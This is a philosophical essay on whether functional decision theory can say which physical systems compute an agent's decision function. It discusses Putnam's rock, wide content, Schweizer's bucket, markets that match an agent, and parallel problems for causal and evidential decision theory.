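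An FDT agent shouldn't care what the symbols in a predictor's simulation mean. Suppose that a foreign parliament reverses the meaning of the minus sign at midnight. On a semantic account, every calculator in the country then begins to compute a different function, although none of them displays anything new. Now suppose that the predictor lives there, that her simulation marks its answer with the same sign, and that a machine reads only the shape of the mark and fills the box accordingly. If the agent counts the simulation as an instance only when its mark means what her own output means, she may take one box before midnight and both boxes after it. But the machine puts the same money in the box either way, so the new law gives her no reason to change her choice.

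If outside observers could assign content as they pleased, the arbitrariness MacAskill objects to would return. For example, an agent who wanted to take both boxes could decide that the simulation's answer was about the weather rather than the boxes.

### Content without an interpreter

Nobody assigned content to the agent's thoughts, so a semantic account of her brain's computation requires her brain states to have content that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Philosophers have proposed several natural sources of such content, and each has different consequences for FDT.

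One account of representation relies on correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire usually causes it. In the smoking case, the lesion makes people love smoking, so it carries information about what the agent will do. If carrying information were enough for representation, and representing her choice were enough for dependence, she would have to let the lesion vary with her decision, and she would give up smoking. Fred Dretske, who helped develop this approach, reserved "representation" for states that can be wrong. He held that a state can be wrong because it has the function of indicating something. The lesion has no such function. This solves the problem, but only by relying on purposes, which were already difficult to apply to accidental duplicates and jammed machines.

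Content may also come from a state's causal role. On some theories, a state represents something if its causal relations to other states match the relations within what it represents. But Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that an internal structure's content depends on which algorithm it helps to implement, so lax standards for implementation may let in too many claims about content. If Putnam's mapping f were good enough to give r4 the role of ONE-BOX, it would also give r4 the content of ONE-BOX. Anyone who explains content by causal role must therefore exclude such mappings without appealing to content.

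In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea argues that content may have no single source, and recommends looking at successful models of information processing in psychology and neuroscience to see what fixes content in each. This may work for brains that scientists understand well, but in other cases the approach could leave it vague whether a state represents anything.

MacAskill's series of cases makes this a problem for FDT. It starts with a physical process that isn't a predictor but causes people both to favour one-boxing and to find money in the opaque box. The process gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor. FDT recommends two-boxing in the first case and one-boxing in the last, so a tiny physical change between them must reverse its recommendation. If a process's effects can depend on the agent only once it represents her, the reversal comes where representation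 begins, and nobody expects to find a precise point where that happens.

The reversal is less abrupt if the agent treats a borderline case as a matter of confidence. Suppose that her confidence that the prediction depends on her is q. If it does, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more to her, and if it doesn't, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She should take one box if

q × $979,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

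which holds if q is above about 0.001. As q rises along the series, the advantage of two-boxing shrinks steadily, and her choice switches only when it reaches zero. This treats vagueness as a kind of uncertainty, which not every philosopher of vagueness would allow. But it is hard to see why her choice should be more sharply defined than the cases are.

### What a predictor represents

FDT already involves semantic content. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the predictor having an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, and that function takes as inputs the agent's beliefs and goals, which are about things. The rock has no beliefs or goals, so it seems that nothing in it could be the function's input.

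But the function may need less content than this suggests. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* distinguishes mathematical from cognitive content. In Newcomb's problem, the numbers 0.99 and 1,000,000 would be mathematical content, whereas boxes and money would be cognitive content. FDT's formula multiplies probabilities by utilities, and the products are the same whether the prize is in a box or a barrel. So a system could compute the function with states that stand for the right numbers, even if they don't stand for boxes.

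It also matters what a predictor represents. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and that the English tend to take both. A predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish can then do better than chance. She represents the agent as taking one box, but she would have made the same prediction if the agent's function had favoured two-boxing. An FDT agent who knows this should take both boxes. MacAskill reports that Demski suggested accepting this result, and he objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to rest on the predictor's method. Whether or not that objection to FDT is fair, the example shows that the predictor has to represent the agent's function and not just the agent. She also has to represent the function accurately, since if she misunderstood it, her predictions might not follow it.

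### Agents in different surroundings

In the 1970s, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula from H₂O. It looks and tastes the same as water, and people there call it "water". Many philosophers agree with him that when someone on Earth and her double on Twin Earth each say "I want water", they want different things. On this view, their thoughts have different contents because their surroundings differ, even if their brains work in exactly the same way. Philosophers call content that depends on a thinker's surroundings wide content.

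Suppose these two people play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each is paid in bottles of her local liquid, worth as much to her as the dollars in the original game. They go through the same steps and press corresponding buttons. If computing the same function requires having thoughts with the same content, they compute different functions, so each holds the other's choice fixed and defects. Each gets the equivalent of $1,000, but would have gotten the equivalent of $1,000,000 if both had cooperated.

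An FDT agent therefore needs an account on which wide content can vary without changing the computation. Tyler Burge's view, at least as Shagrir understands it, is too strict, because every change in content changes the computation. Individualists hold that a system's computational structure depends only on its physical structure and the laws of nature. This is compatible with wide content. As *Miscomputing Individualistically* puts it, causal connections to water can affect what we think about without affecting the underlying computational structure. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, likewise argues that psychologists should classify mental states without reference to features of the environment. Shagrir is no individualist, but his account also lets the two people share a computation, because only which physical states have the same content as one another matters, not what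 that content is.

Accounts that count the double as computing the agent's function have trouble excluding the economy. Suppose that some market turns prices into trades according to a table that matches the agent's decision function for every input. Its prices have content because they carry information about how scarce wheat and steel are. Suppose also that this content groups the prices as the agent's table requires. By Shagrir's standard, the market then computes what she computes. A stricter standard would exclude the market because wheat isn't money in a box, but it would also exclude the double because her liquid isn't water. Content therefore gives a reason to ignore the rock, which has none, but it can't distinguish a market that matches the agent's whole function from a double who does.

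## Replies that accept many instances

A market that happens to match an agent's whole decision function meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for computing that function. A defender of FDT may therefore want a reply that works even if there are instances of the function that nobody intended. She can argue that other theories need an account of implementation just as much, or she can accept the unintended instances and work out what an agent should do about them.

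### Computation in theories of mind

MacAskill argued that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process is running. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski answers that he needs such facts for other purposes anyway. He needs them for anthropic reasoning, in which someone who may have copies or simulations asks which of them she is. He also needs them for ethics, because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it is running. On his view, physical facts matter only insofar as they settle which computation is running, so it makes no difference what the organism is made of.

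This reply works only against people who already think that minds are computational. Demski recognizes this, and asks what view of consciousness MacAskill holds if he doesn't think so. The reply also shows only that several theories need an account of computation, not that anyone has one, and Demski doesn't offer one. He treats the economy that shifts with an agent's choice as a sign that an account is wrong, not as a result that an FDT agent should accept.

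He points to formal models in which theories like FDT are well defined. In one, the agent will take only one act, but what she can and can't prove gives her a definite set of possibilities to compare. Another represents a decision problem as a game with a single player. These models help with the problem of supposing something impossible. But whoever sets up such a model has already decided which events follow from the agent's choice, so she can't use it to decide whether to include a rock.

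Putnam's construction may be as much of a problem for theories of mind as it is for FDT. Bishop has long used it against computational theories of consciousness, in an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) restates the argument. Suppose that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. If any physical system runs any computation over a finite period, given a suitable mapping, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy are all conscious. Bishop and Nasuto think a theory that can't distinguish conscious systems from rocks has failed to explain consciousness.

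They conclude that computation is only an observer's description of a system, and that consciousness depends on how a living body produces and maintains itself. An FDT agent can't use this criterion to exclude the rock, because her hypotheticals need to include both her twin, who has a metabolism, and the predictor's simulation, which doesn't.

Another weakness of the comparison with theories of mind is that FDT and those theories may depend on different facts. A lookup table of the agent's choices is an instance of her, but a computationalist about the mind need not think that the table suffers whenever she does. Unused branches of a program may matter to her choice without mattering to any experience. FDT could therefore survive even if Bishop refuted every computational theory of consciousness. Conversely, an FDT agent might have a complete theory of which computations feel pain and still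 not know what depends on her.

### Schweizer's bucket of water

Schweizer defends computational theories of mind without restricting implementation. He supposes that cognitive scientists discover the computational architecture of the human mind. On the simple mapping account, a bucket of water implements that architecture too. This is not absurd by itself, because it doesn't follow that the bucket has a mind. That conclusion needs a further premise, which Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis, that whatever implements the right architecture thereby has a mind.

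Schweizer rejects that premise. He points out that biologists have no simple sufficient condition for when a collection of cells is a brain, and he thinks that cognition likewise comes in degrees, from amoebas through molluscs and cats to people. He would therefore answer "Yes, and so what?" to someone who told him that the bucket implements the architecture of the mind.

The argument against FDT has the same structure, with the bridge principle in place of the sufficiency thesis.

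| Step | Theory of mind | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal implementation | The bucket implements the mind's architecture | The rock implements the agent's decision function |
| Sufficiency | Whatever implements the architecture has a mind | Whatever implements the function depends on its output |
| Absurd conclusion | The bucket has a mind | The rock depends on the agent's decision |

Soares and Levinstein can't give Schweizer's answer, because they hold that all instantiations of a function vary together. But a defender who amends the definition of subjunctive dependence to require covariation can agree that the rock implements the agent and ask why that should matter.

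Schweizer admits that if implementation explains less, as it does on his answer, something else has to explain more. He calls this a "conservation of explanatory force". He proposes to start from whatever needs explaining. For example, someone who models a vending machine wants to know how coins lead to cans of cola, so the inputs in her model must be actual coins and the outputs actual cans. The states in between must follow the causal route through the machine. Countless other mappings of the machine exist, but they are irrelevant to her project. A theory of mind similarly starts from abilities such as holding a conversation. The bucket has no such abilities, so the theory has nothing to explain about it.

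An FDT agent also has a project, which is to choose well. She can therefore ignore the rock, as Schweizer ignores the bucket, but she cannot ignore the economy, because it affects her payoffs.

She also can't judge mappings by their predictive success alone, which is how Schweizer judges computational descriptions. In the smoking case, the lesion strongly predicts who smokes, so a mapping that pairs smoking with a diseased artery would predict very well. To exclude it, she has to ask whether the artery would have been different if she had decided differently. Schweizer's requirement that a mapping follow the causal route from input to output helps exclude it, since the artery doesn't take her situation as an input and compute a choice from it.

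The causal and counterfactual conditions that other philosophers place on implementation therefore become conditions on dependence. This still helps a defender of FDT, because she only has to say which systems would vary with the agent's decision, not settle what computation is.

### Matches that an agent can use

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a blog post from July 2026, turns a similar attitude into a procedure:

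1. The agent works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth.
2. She looks for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each match, she finds the choice that would be best if that part of the world responded as the match implies. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her.
4. If the best of these choices is worth more than CDT's act, she makes it. If not, she follows CDT.

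The post leaves open whether two processes are "really" the same algorithm. It relies on methods that programmers and scientists already use, such as giving both processes a wide variety of inputs and trying hard to make them diverge. It suggests randomized trials to test whether a supposed predictor responds to people's decisions or just reads a gene correlated with them. A match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike only to a low offer, which would be enough if the agent were deciding about a low offer.

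The post observes that nobody has proposed a plausible match between the economy and a person's brain that the person could exploit, or given a reason to think one exists.

This is a sensible reason not to worry about the economy in practice, but the requirement that a match be probable is too strict. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if she is more than about 0.1% confident that the prediction depends on her. So an improbable match can matter if enough money depends on it, and more money depends on the economy than on the choice in Newcomb's problem.

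### A $30 trillion side effect

Suppose that the agent is confident about the predictor, so that one-boxing is worth $979,000 more to her than two-boxing. She also suspects that some part of the economy computes her decision function, and that if the function's output were two-boxing, the economy would be $30 trillion better off. This is roughly what the United States produces in a year. If she values a dollar in anyone's pocket as much as one in her own, and gives this dependence a probability of p, she should take both boxes if

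p × $30,000,000,000,000 > $979,000

which holds if p is above about 3.3 in 100 million, or 1 in 31 million.

The result depends on what she cares about. If she cares only about her own money, and the gain is divided equally among 340 million people, her share is about $90,000, so she takes one box even if she is certain of the dependence.

Very small chances of enormous gains cause trouble for expected utility theory in general, so the critic's complaint must be that FDT gives the agent a reason to take seriously a chance she would otherwise ignore. Whether it does depends on how closely something must match her decision function to count as an instance of it. Suppose a market is equally likely to give either of two responses to each situation. If we fix in advance which response corresponds to which of her choices, the chance that the market agrees with her in 25 different situations is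 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million, which is already too small to change her choice. Real markets don't respond at random, but a person's decision function also covers far more than 25 situations.

The critic can reply that the economy has many parts and that one can label each of them in many ways. Searching through a thousand candidates does make a match about a thousand times as likely, but requiring agreement in ten more situations roughly cancels that gain. Liberal implementation removes this protection against chance matches, because it lets the critic choose the labels after the event and requires agreement only in the situation that arises.

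### When opposite possibilities cancel

So far the agent has considered only the possibility that two-boxing would help the economy. She should also consider the possibility that one-boxing would help it by the same amount. Let p₁ be the probability of the first and p₂ the probability of the second. She should take both boxes only if

(p₁ − p₂) × $30 trillion > $979,000

If the two probabilities are equal, the economy doesn't affect her decision, however high they are. If the match is purely accidental, she has some reason to think they are equal, because for every way of pairing two-boxing with a boom and one-boxing with a slump, another swaps them, and she may have no evidence favoring either. The boom and the slump don't have to be the same size, since swapping the two outputs exactly reverses the economic difference between them.

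But if a match is likely, the two possibilities have to be almost equally likely to cancel out. Under liberal implementation, she can be nearly certain that the economy matches her somehow. If she then thinks it 50.000002% likely that two-boxing is the output that helps, and 49.999998% likely that one-boxing is, the expected difference is $1.2 million and she takes both boxes. Nobody can justify probabilities that precise. If she instead thinks the chance of any match is below 3 in 100 million, she doesn't need to compare the two possibilities.

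The agent also has to consider all the possible matches together. Read literally, the procedure in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* has her evaluate them one at a time and act on the best. Suppose that each of the two opposite matches with the economy has a probability of one in a million. Each then offers an expected gain of $30 million, far more than she can gain from her match with the predictor. The $1,000 in box A breaks the tie between them in favor of two-boxing, so she takes both boxes and loses $979,000 in expectation. She avoids this mistake if she calculates the value of each option across all the possible matches, as in the ordinary formula for expected utility.

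The possibilities may also fail to cancel because the agent has some idea of what she will do. A mapping has to fit the actual run, so the output she actually gives is paired with the real economy. If she is nearly certain that she will take both boxes, she will pair two-boxing with the real economy and one-boxing with some unspecified alternative. Most arbitrary changes to a working economy would do damage, so one-boxing looks dangerous. If she had expected to take one box, two-boxing would have looked dangerous instead, so she would end up doing whatever she already expected to do. An agent in the habit of two-boxing would never find a reason to stop. To avoid this, she should leave the economy unchanged in both hypotheticals unless something determines how it would respond.

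The effects of an agent's decision through other instances do not always cancel. Suppose that a bank has modelled its lending program on the agent, and that the output corresponding to two-boxing leads it to make a loan worth $2 million to her. She has evidence that the dependence runs in this direction and none that it runs in the other, so no opposite effect cancels it. She should take both boxes. This is not absurd, because the bank's program depends on her decision in the same way as the predictor's simulation does.

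Demski looks for a similar connection in MacAskill's example of a predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why the agent takes both boxes. When she imagines taking one box, she might then imagine that tenth of Scots doing the same. He adds that a 10% change might be too small to alter the prediction. On this view, she can have many instances, or near instances, without being able to do much through them.

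The hardest case is a market that matches her whole decision function by accident. Its responses to other situations determine which trade corresponds to two-boxing, just as a calculator's responses to other sums determine how it writes each number. The opposite pairing is therefore no longer an equally good description, and the effects on the economy don't cancel. (The market still has to be facing the input that corresponds to her own situation. If it is facing a different one, it gives the output for that input, which she hasn't supposed to be any different.)

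A defender of FDT might exclude this market by requiring a reason for the match, such as a shared upbringing or a programmer who copied the agent. But that requirement would also exclude the copy of her that lightning made in a swamp, and she does much better if she cooperates with the copy. If FDT is right about the copy, she should treat the market the same way once she knows that it matches her, and give up $979,000 for the sake of $30 trillion. The example seems absurd mostly because she has no reason to believe in such a market. She would need to have watched it agree with her in many situations, and by then she would probably suspect that the match was not an accident.

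## Whether causal and evidential decision theory face the same problem

An agent who follows CDT or EDT doesn't have to ask whether a market computes her decision function, but she does have to know what her own act is, and a physical description of the world doesn't pick out acts any more than it picks out computations. When she reaches for box B, many atoms move, and nothing in a complete list of their positions marks the event as "taking one box" rather than "stretching an arm". If every decision theory needs someone to divide the physical world into acts, the critic may be blaming FDT for a difficulty that all three theories have. Demski writes in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the problems behind FDT's indeterminacy seem to him to be problems for other theories too. Oesterheld, in *Naturalized induction*, raises a similar worry about CDT and EDT alone.

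### Renaming and regrouping acts

The standard version of EDT comes from Richard Jeffrey. As Schwarz explains in *Objects of Choice* (2020), Jeffrey treated acts, states of the world and outcomes as propositions, so choosing an option means making a proposition true. To evaluate an option, an EDT agent needs only the probability of each outcome given that proposition.

This means that arbitrary labels don't affect her decision. She can call taking only box B "ONE-BOX", "une boîte" or "act 17", and the probability that the box is full, given that she does it, is still 0.99. It doesn't matter either if someone declares that the rock's region r4 also means ONE-BOX, because the declaration is not evidence about the box. If the rock's behaviour were evidence about her payoffs, she would take it into account whatever the rock computed.

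One qualification is that she has to know what the names stand for. Weirich (2010), in *Utility and framing*, argues that an option's utility depends on how one specifies it, even for a cognitively perfect agent who lacks only empirical information. For example, an agent who doesn't know that the left box is the opaque one may value "taking the left box" and "taking the opaque box" differently, although both describe the same movement.

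Regrouping events is riskier than renaming them. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a shrub whose berries might be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are blueberries, so if she eats one, she eats a blueberry. But "I eat a blueberry" can't be one of her options, because it rules out the poison she is worried about. Suppose she values a blueberry at 1 and poisoning at −100, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the berries are poisonous. Then "I eat a blueberry" is worth 1, while "I eat a berry from this shrub" is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2. CDT goes wrong in the same way if it admits "I eat a blueberry" as an option, since supposing that she eats a blueberry also rules out poison.

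Even "I raise my arms" contains too much information. It entails that the agent has arms, so an agent who would hate to be a brain in a vat would seem to have a reason to raise them. In a blog post, Schwarz considers weakening such a proposition to "either I have no hand or I raise it". But if the agent has no hand, both this and the corresponding proposition about lowering it are true, so the two options overlap, although they were supposed to be alternatives.

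EDT therefore needs a rule about which propositions are options. Without one, a critic could count "I take both boxes and the stock market booms" as an option, and it has a high expected utility. The obvious reply is that the agent can't make this proposition true by deciding to, and this reply doesn't require a theory of computation.

The rule also has to specify how finely to divide acts. Suppose the predictor is 99.9% accurate about people who take one box quickly and 90% accurate about people who hesitate first. Quick one-boxing is then worth $999,000 to an EDT agent, and hesitant one-boxing is worth $900,000. If she treats them as a single option and thinks she is equally likely to do either, one-boxing is worth $949,500. Now suppose someone offers her $960,000 to walk away from both boxes. She accepts if one-boxing is a single option, but refuses if quick one-boxing is a separate option.

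The right way to divide her options depends on what she controls. If she can decide to be quick, she should evaluate quick one-boxing separately. But if she can't control whether she hesitates, she can't choose to get the $999,000.

Schwarz gives an example where the coarser description is plainly wrong. Someone will reward an agent for closing her eyes unintentionally and punish her for closing them intentionally. She can't close them unintentionally by deciding to, so she sensibly keeps them open. Since she is keeping them open on purpose, if they closed, it would probably be by accident. "I close my eyes" therefore has a high expected utility under both CDT and EDT, even though she would be punished if she chose to do it. To avoid this, Schwarz proposes that a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it. "I intentionally close my eyes" entails "I close my eyes", so if the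 first is an option, the second is not.

### What an agent can choose

What an agent controls is less clear than the examples so far suggest. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary actions. He illustrates the difficulty with ordinary actions in a passage that Schwarz quotes, in which a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and of the things she is able to do, fording it has the highest expected utility. But she seriously doubts that she can, so Hedden thinks she ought not to ford it. If her options are decisions, she can take the doubt into account by asking what would probably happen if she *decided* to ford the creek.

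This would suit a defender of CDT or EDT, because an agent's options would then depend only on her mind and nobody would have to interpret her movements. But Koon argues in *Options Must Be External* (2020) that options can't depend only on the mind. According to Koon, Hedden requires that an agent's options include only what she is able to do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Any agent could have a mental duplicate whom a bus will kill a microsecond from now. The duplicate has no time even to make a decision, so she has no options. If duplicates always have the same options, then no agent has any. Koon keeps the requirement of ability and concludes that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside her mind.

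Schwarz objects that descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and so chooses, in effect, among thousands of ways of holding his rifle. "I decide to hit the target" doesn't distinguish between them. A list of the forces in his joints would, but he doesn't know what those forces are. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact configuration of forces, it wouldn't be irrational of him to fail to win it.

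Schwarz develops his own solution for robots first. Suppose a robot's decision module can send a motor command L, which usually moves the robot left but fails if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. To the things to which the robot assigns probabilities, Schwarz adds a primitive element L*, which describes neither the command nor the movement. The robot learns from experience that, given L*, it moves left with probability 0.8, say, and otherwise stays where it is. When it selects L*, a reliable mechanism produces L, and Schwarz holds that L* represents L only in this causal sense. He suggests that people choose in the same way, with more complicated "control states" in place of motor commands.

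If this is right, physics doesn't need to label acts. The robot's wiring determines which command follows L*, and the robot can observe what that command does, even if a critic declares that L* "really" means moving right. An FDT agent can use the same idea to connect her deliberation to her own hand, which helps with the problem of which function she computes. But no such mechanism connects her deliberation to her twin.

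Someone who accepts liberal implementation could still object that the robot's probabilities are only one of many interpretations of its circuits. That objection would apply to all three theories, because each starts from an agent who has beliefs and goals.

### Raising one's cholesterol

A CDT agent needs to know what her act would bring about, not just how likely an outcome is given the act. What it would bring about can depend on which variables she uses to describe the world. Spirtes and Scheines show this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. HDL tends to prevent heart disease and LDL tends to cause it, but researchers who don't know that there are two kinds measure only total cholesterol.

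| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If someone with low total cholesterol raised it to medium with a drug that increases HDL, her risk of heart disease would fall from 40% to 10%. If the drug increased LDL instead, her risk would double to 80%. "Raising total cholesterol" therefore has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider several honest answers: reporting both figures, weighting them by how likely each kind of change is, or saying "can't tell". Reporting only one figure would be misleading, but a randomised trial would do this, and its results wouldn't show that they depend on how the experimenters raised the total.

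An EDT agent can assign a single probability to heart disease given medium total cholesterol more easily than a CDT agent can. In the example's population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, the probability of heart disease is about 0.61, because most of them have high LDL. But this number is of little use to an agent who knows which drug she is about to take. She should condition on taking that drug, just as a CDT agent should ask what that drug would cause.

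An agent can remove the ambiguity by choosing variables that she can set in only one way, or in several ways whose differences don't matter. In another version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so the risk at the medium level is 0.3 whichever kind is high. How one reaches that level may still matter for other diseases. A CDT agent therefore needs only a division of the world that is fine enough for the outcomes she cares about, not a uniquely correct one.

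FDT has the same kind of ambiguity with the three-level component, which has two voltages for two-boxing, and the agent can again resolve it by learning more about the mechanism. She can't do this with the rock, because no fact about it favours one of the regions that could stand for TWO-BOX over the others.

### How the world would have been different

Even with suitable variables, a CDT agent has to consider acts she won't perform, and it may be vague what would have happened if she had performed them. On Lewis's theory, we answer such questions by considering the possible worlds in which she acts differently and looking at those most similar to ours. Lewis gave rough priorities for judging similarity, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, but no exact measure.

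There may be no fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, if you left a coin in your pocket, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads had you tossed it. Schwarz leaves open whether an act that nobody performs would have had one complete set of consequences or a range of them. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, discusses what someone ought to do in such cases. A CDT agent can usually handle them. With the coin, she can give each side a probability of one half and calculate expected utility as usual.

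In Newcomb's problem, however, the choice of interpretation affects her decision. Schwarz thinks the natural answer to "what would happen if you took only the empty box?" is that you would get nothing. But he allows that, with a very reliable predictor, the question also has a "backtracking" interpretation, in which you would have got a million because the predictor would have foreseen your choice. CDT requires the first interpretation, so its defenders have to say why that is the one that matters for choice.

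Determinism makes this harder. If the past and the laws of nature together determine that an agent takes both boxes, then either the past or the laws would have been different had she taken only one. Lewis kept most of the past fixed and allowed a "miracle", a small departure from the actual laws, shortly before the act.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, used a bet on the past to argue that this leads CDT astray. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. She is certain that determinism is true and must take one of two bets:

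| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

The agent can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. An EDT agent therefore takes Bet 2.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson reply that cases like this don't refute CDT, because not every counterfactual is relevant to deliberation. They amend the theory to exclude the irrelevant ones. Toby Solomon thinks the deeper difficulty is that the table contains impossible combinations. If the past causes the agent to take Bet 2, she can't take Bet 1 and win $10. He argues that CDT can't give such combinations zero probability without weakening its case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's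 problem.

CDT is therefore unclear about what to hold fixed, but usually this doesn't matter. If a drug lowers someone's risk of heart disease, it does so whether we imagine her taking it because of a small miracle or because of a slightly different past. It matters when an agent's payoffs depend on the past or the laws in a way that is tied to her choice, as in Ahmed's bet.

### Supposing the impossible

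Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT also requires agents to imagine something impossible, because a CDT agent supposes that her physical act changes while her decision function behaves the same. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, questions this. He says that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing. He adds that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options.

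Schwarz's reply works if "your decision function" means whichever function your brain happens to compute, since your brain could have computed a different one. An FDT agent can't avoid the impossibility this way, because she supposes that one particular function has an output it doesn't have. Schwarz asks why she couldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary contingent proposition. But this has the same problem as supposing that she uses a different function, since the predictor modelled the one she actually uses.

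The impossible supposition also makes her probabilities incoherent. If she supposes that a function has the wrong output but stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, she is certain of the axioms but not of the function's actual output, which follows from them. Schwarz points out that this breaks the ordinary laws of probability. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives CDT from more basic constraints on preference, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something.

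Schwarz also notes that philosophers understand suppositions about a particular event fairly well, whereas a supposition about a function is not confined to one place or time. For example, if FDT recommended two-boxing, every agent who ever followed it would two-box in that problem.

In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replies that an agent can have sensible probabilities without being certain of everything that follows from her beliefs. He cites logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But he concedes that researchers have so far used it only to define conditionals closer in spirit to EDT, not the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs.

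Demski also argued that CDT can't avoid mathematical counterfactuals, because "physics is math". Another commenter replied that one can still ask what would happen if a physical system's state suddenly changed, even if the system is described mathematically. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

His point about EDT is stronger. A computer program that follows EDT may be able to prove what it is going to do. It then gives every other act a probability of zero, so evaluating those acts with the usual formula for conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Schwarz notes that many philosophers and mathematicians have denied that conditional probabilities are always undefined in such cases. Even if they are right, someone still has to say what the probabilities should be when the agent can logically rule out the act. But EDT has this difficulty only with agents who know a lot about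 themselves. An FDT agent considers an impossible output whenever she compares two options, even if she doesn't yet know which one is impossible.

### Finding the other instances

A CDT or EDT agent has to identify one act, her own. An FDT agent also has to find everything else that computes her decision function. A case from Schwarz shows how much can depend on this search. Someone is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure that it would make her life miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, so under FDT she should have a child and be miserable.

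Under CDT, she needn't know how her father decided, because she can't affect whether he had her. Under EDT, she is already certain that she exists, so her choice gives her no bad news about it. Under FDT, her happiness depends on whether the process in her father's head computed her function on the same input. If he had reached the same decision by a different function that didn't depend on hers, she should remain childless. Under FDT, she could therefore know everything about her own body and its effects and still not know what to do.

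One reply is that CDT also takes its most important ingredient for granted. It starts from a description of a problem's causal structure and doesn't explain how an agent learns that structure. Demski reports that Yudkowsky made this point in defence of timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT. Demski concludes that CDT is as incomplete as FDT in this respect.

This is partly right, because causal structure can be hard to learn. Spirtes and Scheines ask what a researcher could infer from data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases when there may be hidden common causes. There are twelve questions about whether changing one of these four variables would affect another. If every manipulation is unambiguous, the researcher can answer six of the questions. If manipulations may be ambiguous, as they are for total cholesterol, the researcher can answer only two and should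 say "can't tell" to the rest.

But "can't tell" describes what a researcher knows, and she could learn more from further experiments. She could find out about HDL and LDL and test a drug for each. Demski doubts that FDT is worse off in this respect. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. He suggests that the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other.

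A randomised experiment would count against that conclusion, though the robot might well draw it from watching the two of them agree. If the robot and the copy each tossed their own coin to decide every move, their moves would soon stop matching. The robot would correctly learn that its movements don't cause the copy's, but it would learn nothing about FDT's arrow, because a coin that overrides a decision function doesn't change the function's output. Testing the arrow directly would require making the function give a different output on the same input, which is impossible. The robot can only present both machines with new problems and see whether they still agree. Continued agreement would be good evidence that they compute the same function, but FDT needs a further step to get from this evidence to a claim about what would happen if the function's output were different.

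The parity reply therefore answers only part of MacAskill's objection. Physics doesn't label acts, an agent must decide how finely to divide them, and counterfactuals can be vague, but these problems aren't specific to FDT. MacAskill's calculators do raise a problem specific to FDT. A CDT agent can ask whether one calculator affects the other, and an EDT agent can ask what she can infer about one display from the other, without deciding whether the calculators run the same algorithm. An FDT agent can avoid that question only by defining dependence as covariation, which brings back the impossible supposition.
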